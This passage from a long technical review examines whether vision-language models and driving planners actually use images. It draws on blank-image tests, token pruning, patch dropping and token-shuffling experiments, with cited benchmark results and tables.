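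The other three models lost between 20.5 and 37 points. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5% and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%, both well below the 33% expected from guessing. The black image must have made these two give more wrong or unusable answers. The small changes on the four-option questions about the car's own behaviour mean little. GPT-4o dropped from 25.5% to 24.0%, but it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

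On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with black images. GPT-3.5-turbo graded each answer by comparing it with a reference text under a detailed rubric. Advice to keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians suits almost any street, so such a grader can reward it. But generous grading alone cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because Qwen2-VL-72B's score for predicting movements fell from 49.4 to 5.6 out of 100 under the same grader.

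Xie and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt affected models' answers, as it did when models were told to guess. When the question mentioned the corruption, for instance by referring to a snowy day, most models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not judge the scene. GPT-4o lost up to 14 points, depending on the corruption. LLaVA-1.5's results hardly changed, because it answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

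### Planners without cameras

Researchers on driving had met the same problem two years earlier. The camera-free planner that Zhai and colleagues built in 2023 has just two hidden layers of 512 units and predicts the next three seconds. They added its inputs step by step:

| Inputs | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| + acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
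| + velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| + command (left, straight, right) | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base, a planner with cameras and ego state | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

Velocity and acceleration account for most of the improvement. The last step, from 0.35 m to 0.29 m, comes from adding the command, which contains part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

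The collision measure is too crude to show that the cameras helped. VAD-Base's advantage is only two or three collisions in 4,819 cases. The usual collision check also divides the road into squares half a metre wide, which is so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths count as collisions.

A separately trained camera-free planner can show only that nuScenes does not require images. To test whether a camera-based planner uses them, Li and colleagues intervened on VAD-Base itself later in 2023. They first built a stricter camera-free planner, Ego-MLP, which excluded past positions because a human driver had produced them. Its average error was still only 0.35 m, compared with 0.83 m for continuing straight ahead at the current speed.

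In the blank-image test mentioned earlier, VAD-Base's object-detection score fell from 45.5 to zero and its road-mapping score fell from 47.0 to zero. Yet its path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m, about the same as the 0.45 m error with artificial snow. Halving the reported speed while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m. By this measure, VAD-Base depended far more on the reported speed than on the images from its six cameras.

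The cameras' contribution is clearer on other measures. With blank images, VAD-Base's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, whereas it had fallen slightly under snow, fog, glare and rain. Li and colleagues also introduced a curb collision rate, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. Blank images raised it from 2.47% to 3.71%. Ego-MLP scored 2.93%, clearly worse than the 1.59% of UniAD, a camera-based planner with a larger path error. The images evidently helped the planners stay on the road and avoid obstacles. This hardly affects the average path error, because most of the driving is straight. The curb collision rate can also be misleadingly low, because a planner that registers the car as stationary plans to stay put and rarely crosses a curb.

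Closed-loop tests are harder to pass without vision. When He and colleagues removed the image, the relative loss was 14.6% in closed loop and 7.1% in open loop. But closed-loop tests can be exploited too. In a simulated highway test by de Curtò and colleagues, a policy that always chose "slow" crashed in 3.1% of its runs and covered 514 m on average, while a scripted controller that knew the exact position of every vehicle crashed in 37.5% and covered 445 m. The scripted controller was weak, but the "slow" policy beat it without any input, so a policy can score high on this test without vision.

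### The benchmark or the model?

High accuracy without images does not carry over from one benchmark to the next, which suggests that it depends mainly on the questions rather than the models. The seven models in *Seeing without Looking* fell to near chance without an image on three general benchmarks, POPE, A-OKVQA and MME. When Ahmed and colleagues ran five commercial models on questions from ten fields, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 points in one field to 77.3 in another.

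*Mirage* itself contains good evidence that models use images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For MMMU-Pro, this left 428 of 1,730 questions, all of which GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro had got wrong without the image. With the image, each model answered between 67% and 73% of them correctly. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

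The share of questions removed, about three quarters on each of three benchmarks, overstates how many can be answered from text alone. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Much of the 77% removed from MicroVQA could therefore have been answered correctly by luck. The remaining questions are also harder than the original set by construction, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on them was 15.4%, which is below chance.

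A training experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows that a model can get better at using images while becoming more likely to answer without the right one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions paired only with their correct images. Its accuracy with the correct image rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the share of black or wrong images for which it answered as if the image were correct also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added black and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, that share fell to 6.1%. Accuracy with the correct image was then 51.8%, but the model also refused 22.2% of the valid questions.

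A small loss also doesn't prove that the model can't see, because another input may carry the same information. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a VLM a written list of the objects around the car, with their types and distances, and reported 96% accuracy under severe image corruption. A model with such a list has little need of the picture, even if it can read images well.

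Comparing individual answers tests the model more directly. In the study by Wu and colleagues, answers given without an image matched the original ones in 60.4% of cases, about 10 percentage points more than expected from two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers that are each about half "yes". Wu and colleagues then measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they removed, blackened, blurred or added noise to the image, and trained a simple classifier to predict errors from these changes. Given one wrong and one right answer, the classifier rated the wrong one as riskier 73.6% of the time. A standard method based on how much repeated answers vary did so only 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance, because a model can repeat a wrong guess as consistently as a correct observation. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of such guesses in the model's internal representations.

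## What does reducing the detail in an image show?

A model may need an image but very little of its detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM still commonly used as a test model in this research, turns a picture into 576 visual tokens. In one experiment in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the model kept 95% of its average score on eight benchmarks after three quarters of these tokens were removed at random. Either the tokens are largely redundant or the benchmarks require little detail. Telling which first requires knowing what information each method of reducing detail removes.

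### Before and after the encoder

Downsampling, blurring and dropping patches (turning some squares black) all remove detail from the pixels, so the missing detail never reaches the encoder. For example, if downsampling halves an image's width and height, a letter four pixels wide shrinks to two and may become illegible.

Token pruning and pooling, which averages neighbouring tokens into one, happen after the encoder has mixed information across patches. The token for a car's bonnet may therefore also encode that there is a number plate below it, and that information remains even if pruning discards the plate's own token.

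*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the effect of removing information can depend on the stage at which it is removed. The experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its description of an image from small neighbourhoods. The researchers set a random share of its internal features to zero at various depths and measured how often it still picked the correct one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection. Accuracy was 0.14% with a quarter of the features missing at the first stage, but 73.57% with three quarters missing just before the network's final averaging step. By that step, each feature summarizes a large part of the image, and the network is about to average them all anyway. Part of the early collapse may also come from the gaps themselves, which did not occur in the network's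 training.

Fine detail seems to leave weaker traces. In *Disagree to Prune*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence for the answer by editing pictures only in regions whose tokens pruning would discard. The pruned model's answer rarely changed. The surviving tokens may have recorded that there was a word nearby, but they seldom held enough detail for the model to read it.

In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that downsampling images reduced performance less than pruning tokens on most tasks, even though pruning can leave traces of what it removes. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images of almost any size, so a smaller image produces fewer tokens. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the tokens, the same number as pruning by 75%. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the model kept 91.0% of its performance with the smaller images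 and between 82.7% and 84.9% with four methods that prune or merge tokens. At a 99% reduction, it kept 55.4% with downsampling and 47.3% with the best of the four methods.

Downsampling covers the whole scene evenly, which is enough for a question about the overall picture. Small images are also normal input for a model that handles many sizes, while a token sequence full of gaps is not. The order reversed on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. At a reduction of 88.9%, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 24.8% with downsampling but only to 48.4% with VisionZip, one of the pruning methods. Downsampling blurs every number in the chart, whereas pruning can leave the relevant one sharp. On OCRBench, a test of text recognition, however, downsampling beat all four pruning methods at every reduction level except 99%, perhaps because reading a whole line requires all of its letters.

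### Dropping patches from photographs

In their main experiments, Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and blacked out some of them. With a random half of the patches gone, ResNet-50 was right 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, was right 70% of the time. The larger DeiT-B fell from 81.7% to 75.5%, and to 37% with nine tenths of the image missing.

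They also dropped patches selectively, using another network's attention to locate the main object. *Salient* dropping removes the patches with the most foreground information, and *non-salient* dropping removes those with the least. At the 50% level, DeiT-B scored 68.1% in one condition and 71.3% in the other, but it is unclear which is which because the caption that gives the figures contradicts the paper's definitions. The drop percentages refer to information rather than area, and half of the foreground information may be in a tenth of the pixels.

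Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' resilience to attention, which in the later layers concentrated on the patches still visible. They considered another explanation, that positional encoding lets a transformer reconstruct the scene from a few patches and their positions. To test this, they shuffled the patches. The transformers kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks, and a transformer trained without positional encoding was even less sensitive to the order. Positional encoding therefore seemed to matter little. This evidence is indirect, though, because naming the main object in a photograph may not require the layout of the scene.

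In another test, each photograph was shrunk from 224 to 128 pixels a side and placed in a corner of a black square. DeiT-S recognized 62.9% of these images and ResNet-50 only 5.4%.

ResNet-50 turned out to be a poor representative of convolutional networks, so the contrast with transformers does not apply to all of them. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, repeated the tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with newer architectures. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, Swin is a transformer that works at several scales, and VMamba scans the patches in sequence instead of using attention.

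| Model | Accuracy on intact images | Half of the 16-pixel squares black | Half of the 8-pixel squares black |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 88.8% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B (standard transformer) | 97.5% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| VMamba-B | 98.0% | 90.9% | 58.3% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

ConvNeXt-B did almost as well as the standard transformer with 16-pixel squares and better with 8-pixel ones. This kind of resilience evidently doesn't require attention.

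The last two columns also show that the missing area is a poor measure of the damage. Half of the image is black in both, but a standard transformer typically works with 16-pixel patches, each containing four 8-pixel squares. If each small square has an even chance of turning black, only one patch in 16 stays intact, compared with half of the patches when the squares are larger.

ResNet-50 also did much better when the missing patches were the important ones than when they were random. Malik and colleagues measured 44.8% accuracy with half of the foreground information removed, compared with 2.4% with a random half of the squares removed. Salient dropping can leave large parts of the picture untouched, while random dropping scatters black squares over all of it. The artificial edges probably harmed this network more than the loss of the object did, so its low accuracy under random dropping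 is weak evidence of how much detail it needs.

### Attention against chance

After the encoder has finished, FastV chooses which tokens to discard based on the attention they receive in an early layer of the language model, usually the second. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* tests a version that uses only the attention from the last token of the prompt.

The obvious check is to compare this with choosing tokens at random. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, as a share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance with all its tokens. SparseVLM, another designed method, selects visual tokens by their relevance to the text.

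| Selection | 144 tokens kept (75% pruned) | 64 tokens kept (88.9% pruned) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV, equal share from each part of the image | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV reversed (lowest attention kept) | 70.8% | 61.8% |

(The paper's text gives the heavier level as 87.5%, but keeping 64 of 576 tokens removes 88.9%.) Random selection and pooling beat the two designed methods on nearly two thirds of the benchmarks. One exception was TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs and where SparseVLM was best at both levels.

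Much of FastV's deficit against random selection comes from its bias toward tokens near the end of the sequence. Keeping an equal share of tokens from each part of the image recovered 3.4 points at the lighter pruning level and 9 at the heavier one, but FastV still scored slightly below random selection. Attention does carry some information about which tokens matter, since keeping the lowest-ranked ones was far worse than random selection, although reversing the ranking presumably also reverses the positional bias.

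Random selection looks weaker when individual answers are tracked. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that with 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 kept 79.9% of its correct answers under random selection, 83.1% under FastV and 93.3% under SparseVLM. These figures call for some caution because the paper also puts SparseVLM's overall score at 88.1% of the original. A model that keeps 93.3% of its correct answers cannot fall to 88.1% of its original accuracy, so the two figures must come from different metrics or different runs.

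Pruning also turns some wrong answers into right ones, so the overall score hides losses. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with a fifth of its tokens, Li, Chen and colleagues found losses of 8.85% and gains of 7.76%. Some gains occur because pruning happens to remove whatever misled the model. In other cases, the model seems to rely on the text instead. Some questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong with the full image were answered correctly in every random pruning. Of the questions that fit this pattern with 196 tokens left, the model could also answer about 45% with no image at all. With only 16 tokens left, that share was 76%. The score can therefore stay stable under heavy pruning even if the model is using the image less and guessing more.

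### Newer models and smaller details

Li, Xie and colleagues ran eight pruning methods on InternVL3-38B, a much stronger VLM, and included many tasks that depend on small details. POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is in the picture, and MMBench is a general test. DocVQA consists of questions about documents, and RefCOCO requires the model to locate a described object. ToMe merges similar tokens without using the question. SGL first runs a small VLM on the full image and the question, then keeps the tokens to which the small model attended most.

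| Tokens kept | Method | POPE | MMBench | DocVQA | OCRBench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90.8 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| 10% | ToMe | 88.0 | 80.2 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 26.9 |
| 10% | FastV | 85.8 | 82.2 | 38.8 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| 10% | SGL | 89.6 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 73.4 | 85.6 |
| 2.5% | ToMe | 82.7 | 70.7 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| 2.5% | SGL | 83.0 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 48.1 | 65.3 |

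With a tenth of the tokens, ToMe loses three points on POPE and more than 60 on each of the three detailed tasks. *FastMMoE* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for FastV applied to InternVL3.5. With a quarter of the tokens left, the score on OCRBench fell from 88.6 to 57.4, but the score on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge with images, fell only from 60.7 to 57.9. The small drop on MMMU may have little to do with visual redundancy, since models can answer many questions in its successor, MMMU-Pro, without an image.

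Calling a token "redundant" can mean that other tokens carry the same information or that the token is irrelevant to the question. For example, an invoice contains hundreds of words, but a question about the total needs only one number. SGL can discard 97.5% of the tokens and still score 81.5 on DocVQA because it uses the question to choose which tokens to keep. The discarded tokens might be indispensable for a different question about the same document.

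This also makes failures hard to notice, because no check on the remaining tokens can recover the lost information. Li, Xie and colleagues therefore have a small VLM answer each question from the full image. If its answer differs from the pruned model's, they give the large model more tokens and ask again. At an average budget of 2.5%, this kept 88.4% of full performance, compared with 83.4% for the best of the eight existing methods.

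### Redundant tokens or easy questions?

Li, Chen and colleagues measure how much a question depends on particular tokens by pruning tokens at random ten times. They use only questions that the model answers correctly with the full image. They call a question easy if the model still answers it correctly after at least eight of the ten prunings, and hard if it does so after at most three. With 64 tokens, more than 80% of the questions in POPE, MMBench and MME, another general test, were easy. In TextVQA, 48.5% were hard.

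A simple model explains where such numbers could come from. Suppose an image has *M* tokens, any one of *N* tokens is enough to answer the question, and *B* random tokens survive. The chance that at least one useful token is among them is

*p* = 1 − C(*M* − *N*, *B*) ÷ C(*M*, *B*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *M* = 576 and *B* = 64, a detail that sits in a single token survives 11% of the time. One that ten tokens share survives about 70% of the time, and one that 20 tokens share about 91%. A dog that covers 20 tokens thus makes "Is there a dog?" an easy question, while the name on its collar makes a hard one.

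In this model, the two explanations partly overlap. When any one of many tokens is enough to answer a question, the question needs little detail, and those tokens are redundant for that question. The distinct alternative is that the question needs no image at all. The pruning test cannot rule this out, but the image-removal test can. Without an image, the models in *Seeing without Looking* fell to near chance on POPE, so its questions do require the image, though not much of it.

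Models often fail at reading tasks after random pruning, as the many hard questions in TextVQA show, so the tokens don't all repeat each other's fine details. The high scores on general benchmarks are therefore largely due to the questions, which often don't require those details.

Evidence nevertheless suggests that some models produce more tokens than they need. Xia and colleagues pruned two models with FastV, keeping a quarter of the tokens, and tested both on the same six benchmarks. InternVL3.5 lost 9.95 points on average, but DeepSeek-VL2 lost only 2.66. Because the questions were identical, the difference must come from the models or from how pruning interacts with them. Xia and colleagues also found that neighbouring visual tokens often activate nearly the same parts of the network in the early layers of InternVL3.5's language model, which suggests that the tokens have similar contents.

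Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, looked for the best possible selection of tokens rather than a fast way to select them. For each image, a frontier VLM wrote about 34 varied questions with answers. The search then added tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token that most increased the probability of the right answers to a random sample of these questions. This took about half an hour per image on a high-end GPU. The same set of tokens was then used for every question about the image, including benchmark questions that were not used in the search.

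On 180 images from nine benchmarks, including documents, charts and diagrams, the fifth of the tokens chosen by the search kept 96.2% of the full performance, while the best existing method kept 83.5%. Without the generated questions that resembled the benchmark's own, the search still reached 91.4%. Much of the loss in current methods therefore comes from selecting the wrong tokens rather than from keeping so few. One set of tokens served many different questions, so the discarded tokens' irrelevance to a single question can't explain the result. But the search used known answers, and Cho and colleagues found that long descriptions were still somewhat worse than with the full set of tokens.

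To separate the explanations, a task needs to depend on small, local evidence and have a short answer. Locating objects is less suitable because an answer counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps well enough with the true one. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, randomly pruning 77.8% of tokens left only 23.2% of the original performance on RefCOCO and two related sets, but the model may have found the object and misjudged its edges.

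Paired questions about the same photograph would be a cleaner test, for instance whether there is a road sign and what speed limit it shows. If the model still answers the first question correctly after random pruning but gets the second wrong, it has many tokens for the sign and few for the number. If it still answers both correctly after pruning, but gets both wrong when the image is removed, the tokens duplicate fine detail.

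## What does rearranging an image show?

Shuffling keeps every piece of an image, so a lower score afterwards should come from the lost arrangement. How much of the arrangement is lost depends on when the shuffle happens. Patch shuffling rearranges the image before the encoder receives it, so the parts of a car reach the encoder separated. Token shuffling happens after the encoder has processed the intact image. By then, the token for a tyre may already encode that the car is on the left, and moving the token does not erase that information.

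### From single pixels to large patches

In patch shuffling, the size of the pieces determines what survives. Pieces one pixel wide preserve only the colours. Larger pieces preserve textures and edges, and still larger ones preserve whole parts of objects.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a small ConvNeXt to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. They used a million training images from each collection, and the network was right on 82.0% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then shuffled the images, varying the patch size, and trained a new network on the result.

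Shuffling single pixels in a different order for each image reduced accuracy to 52.2%. Most of the remaining accuracy probably came from colour, because a network given only the average colour of each image still reached 48.5%; one of the collections is much darker than the others. Shuffling 16-pixel patches instead brought accuracy almost back to 82%. A network can evidently tell these collections apart by small details, without the layout of the scenes. A task that depends on layout, such as saying which of two cars is in front, should need much larger patches.

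When Zeng and colleagues used the same pixel order for every image, accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 52.2% when the order differed between images. A network can presumably learn some of a fixed order. Consistency can also matter inside an encoder. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) shuffled the positional encodings of vision transformers and tested how well their tokens matched between two views of a scene. Matching sometimes suffered less when both views shared one permutation than when each had its own.

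Because Zeng and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of shuffling, their results show how much information the shuffled images contain. A network trained on ordinary images may depend on much more. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, measured both with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on small photographs from 100 classes. They shuffled positions inside the network, in the last 30% of its convolutional layers:

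| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 74.10% |
| Intact | Shuffled | 23.49% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07% |
| Shuffled | Intact | 73.74% |

The ordinary network lost two thirds of its accuracy, while the one trained with shuffling lost almost none. The ordinary network therefore depended on an arrangement that the task did not require. Fan and colleagues' shuffle is also harsher than token shuffling because it permutes each feature map separately, which scatters the numbers describing a single spot, whereas token shuffling keeps them together.

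### Same patches, different animal

A shuffled photograph no longer looks like anything, so a network may fail on it just because the input is strange. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, avoid this problem by using pairs of images of animals, both made from the same 16 patches. The patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

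The pairs come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the model computes one correction that makes the picture more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then puts the second correction back in the original order and adds the two together.

The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 1.2% of the time. A network that treated the patches as an unordered set would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would get at least one wrong in every pair and score zero.

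| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Anagram pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| BagNet, sees at most 33 pixels across | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| BagNet, sees at most 9 pixels across | 41.38% | 2.78% |

The first and third networks are transformers of the same size with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but one solved 56 pairs and the other 17. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use arrangement. Rearranging the patches also creates new edges where they meet, and a network could in principle recognize the animal from those. The BagNets, which combine evidence from small windows, would be well placed to do so, but they solved at most four pairs, which rules out this shortcut.

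The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The pictures are generated paintings in black on grey, and a network that processes paintings poorly will fail however well it handles layout. SigLIP may have been trained on more such pictures. Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations of the images, and the results make it less likely that familiarity with paintings explains the whole gap. In ResNet-50, which solved only 12 pairs, a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches were more similar at every layer than two wolves made of different patches. In EVA-CLIP G/14, which solved 56, the two wolves were the more similar pair in the second half of the network, and by the final layer sharing patches made no difference to similarity.

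They also restricted DINOv2's attention. The score collapsed when each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, most of all when they applied this limit in the middle layers. Blocking attention to nearby patches instead changed the score little. The encoder thus combines distant parts of a picture well before its last layer, and token shuffling happens only after that.

### Shuffling the tokens of LLaVA-1.5

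In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B just before they entered the language model. In He and colleagues' terms, this is global shuffling, because the contents move while the positions stay in order.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2% | 77.35% | −0.85 |
| POPE (is the object there?) | 87.3% | 87.10% | −0.20 |
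| GQA (general questions) | 61.36% | 58.62% | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (includes left–right and up–down questions) | 56.59% | 56.26% | −0.33 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", much as simple text classifiers treat a document as a bag of words. POPE is a weak test of this, since recognizing that there is a dog in the picture doesn't require knowing where it is. CV-Bench 2D is more relevant, but LLaVA-1.5 answered little more than half of it correctly to begin with, so its score could not fall as far.

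In a second experiment, they averaged neighbouring tokens to reduce the 576 to 256, 64, 16 or just one, and retrained the model each time. The worst loss on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D was 8.5%, even with a single token for the whole image. They give two possible reasons: the model relies more on what is in the picture than on where it is, or the benchmarks hardly test layout. The retraining favours the second explanation, as it did with VGG-16, because it shows how little detail a model needs for these questions once it has adapted. The single token can also retain some layout information if each of the 576 tokens it averages carries information about what is where.

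#### The explanation by token size

Qi and colleagues attribute the weak effect of token order to the large magnitude of the visual token vectors. LLaVA's language model uses *rotary positional encoding*. In attention, each token has a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. Rotary encoding rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, so the match also depends on the distance between the tokens.

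On 5,000 images with captions, the visual tokens had lengths (norms) between about 10 and 1,000, while those of the text tokens lay between about 0.3 and 1. The attention score between a query *q* and a key *k* is

*s* = ‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖ cos *φ* ÷ √*d*

where *φ* is the angle between them, which the positions help determine, and *d* is the number of dimensions. Very long keys would give the image enormous scores and drown out the text. Qi and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to scale these scores down, which would explain why image tokens get little attention in practice. The attention weight *α* of an image token then responds to a change in angle by

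∂*α*/∂*φ* = *α* (∂*s*/∂*φ* − Σₖ *α*ₖ ∂*s*ₖ/∂*φ*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Since *α* multiplies the whole expression, a token that gets little attention also responds little to its position.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that queries and keys grow with the size of the tokens. LLaVA's language model rescales every token to a standard size before computing queries and keys, which removes most of the difference. The last step is sound, but it applies to any token that receives little attention, whatever its size.

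#### The proposed fix

Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with its visual token vectors scaled down to the typical length of text token vectors. In a second version, they also added features from the encoder's intermediate layers, which keep more local detail. To test both versions, they drew 500 pictures of two to six coloured shapes and wrote 3,000 questions about them that knowledge of the world does not help answer, such as whether the circle is below the square.

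| Version | All questions on the drawings | Relative position, by colour | Relative position, by shape | CV-Bench 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.63% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 56.59% |
| Shorter tokens | 59.30% | 42.4% | 32.8% | 59.91% |
| Shorter tokens and intermediate layers | 64.80% | 47.2% | 40.8% | 58.69% |

Shrinking the tokens raised overall accuracy by 2.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy on relative position by shape. Using the intermediate layers contributed twice as much of the improvement on the drawings as shrinking the tokens did. That larger contribution is little evidence about token size, because the intermediate layers give the language model more of the layout the encoder has already extracted. Qi and colleagues likewise conclude that the two changes work through different mechanisms.

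Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that shuffling LLaVA-1.5's tokens sharply lowers its accuracy on a synthetic benchmark where the objects themselves give no clue to the answer. The small losses in the first table therefore depend at least partly on the choice of benchmarks.

### Layout in the background tokens

If the tokens encode the image's layout, a model can answer spatial questions without using the order of the tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for this layout information in five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

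They first trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. It learned to tell from a square's tokens whether the square was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and was almost always correct on new pictures. They then applied it to the empty background, which was not part of its training. The probe labelled the background tokens above and below the left square "left", and did the same for the middle and right squares, so its labels divided the picture into vertical strips.

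The earlier paper *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* seems to conflict with this result, as it found that a token's original position was hard to read from the last layers of an encoder. Both results can be true, because telling left from right takes much less information than locating a token in the grid, and the models also differed.

A probe only shows that information is present. To find out whether the models use it, Cui, Prakash and colleagues exchanged tokens between two pictures. Suppose the first picture has red on the left, green in the middle and blue on the right, and the second has red and blue swapped. They replaced the tokens in the first picture's left strip with those from the second picture's right strip, and the tokens in its right strip with those from the second picture's left strip. The left side of the first picture still contains a red square,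 but its tokens now come from a red square that was on the right.

When asked what was to the left of green, Qwen2-VL-7B now answered "blue". It followed the layout information inside the tokens, even though their order in the sequence still had red on the left. When the researchers swapped only the squares' tokens and left the background alone, the answer did not reliably change. The model therefore relies partly on the background to locate objects.

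The strips come from the encoder's positional encoding. Gemma's encoder adds a position vector to each patch at the start, and the strips are already present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds position information only through attention, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

#### The language model as a backup

The researchers also removed this information by replacing each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of a single square of the same colour, placed in the middle, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 100% to 60% on coloured squares and to 43% on pictures of objects, where guessing gives 33%. Gemma-3-4b's accuracy dropped from 98% to 57% on the squares.

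Qwen2-VL-7B still did better than chance because its language model can work out an order itself. With the encoder's layout information removed, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers of the language model was enough to flip the answer. Shuffling tokens after the encoder mainly disrupts the language model's ordering, which Qwen2-VL-7B may hardly need when the encoder's layout information is available.

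Pixtral-12B was the exception. Its language model appeared to construct the order with little help from the encoder, and Pixtral-12B got only 55% of the questions about squares right to begin with. We might learn more about a model like this by shuffling its tokens.

#### Ordinary photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues then tried to strengthen the layout signal in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, by adding their probes' learned directions to every visual token. Using one fixed strength corrected 42.6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes and 26.8% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 7.7% for random directions. They report up to 55% in their introduction, but that figure is an upper bound because it uses the best strength for each question.

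This experiment is less direct than exchanging strips. As described, it makes the same addition to every token, so the addition cannot provide the location of any particular object. It may make existing layout information easier to use or counteract a bias toward one answer.

Cui, Yang and colleagues, a different group, provide better evidence from photographs. They left the pixels unchanged, mirrored only the horizontal positions in either the encoder or the language model, and counted how many left–right answers changed. The table covers questions that each model answered correctly for both the original photograph and its mirror image.

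| What they mirrored | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the encoder | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Positions in the language model | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Reversing the order of the tokens in the language model also changed at most 3% of the answers. These models evidently get information about left and right almost entirely from the encoder.

Only part of the effect in the first row is a true reversal. The questions have two options, so any disturbance that changes the model's answer looks like a reversal. Shifting the encoder's positions by half the width of the image changed 78–84% of the answers. But random permutations that swapped the order of the two objects changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept it, so the order itself matters. Removing the horizontal positions from the encoder lowered accuracy on left–right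 questions to 48–50%, which is chance, while accuracy on up–down questions changed by at most 5.6 points.

A small loss after token shuffling is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores layout. Neither study tested LLaVA-1.5, so nobody has shown that it reads layout from its tokens in the same way, but its shuffling result is what one would expect if it did.

### Moving contents or moving positions

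In closed-loop tests, the performance of the driving model that He and colleagues tested dropped more under positional shuffling, which moves the position indices, than under global shuffling, which moves the contents. They take this as a sign that spatial indexing matters. The architecture suggests another possible reason, but it is an inference from how attention works, and none of these papers tests it directly.

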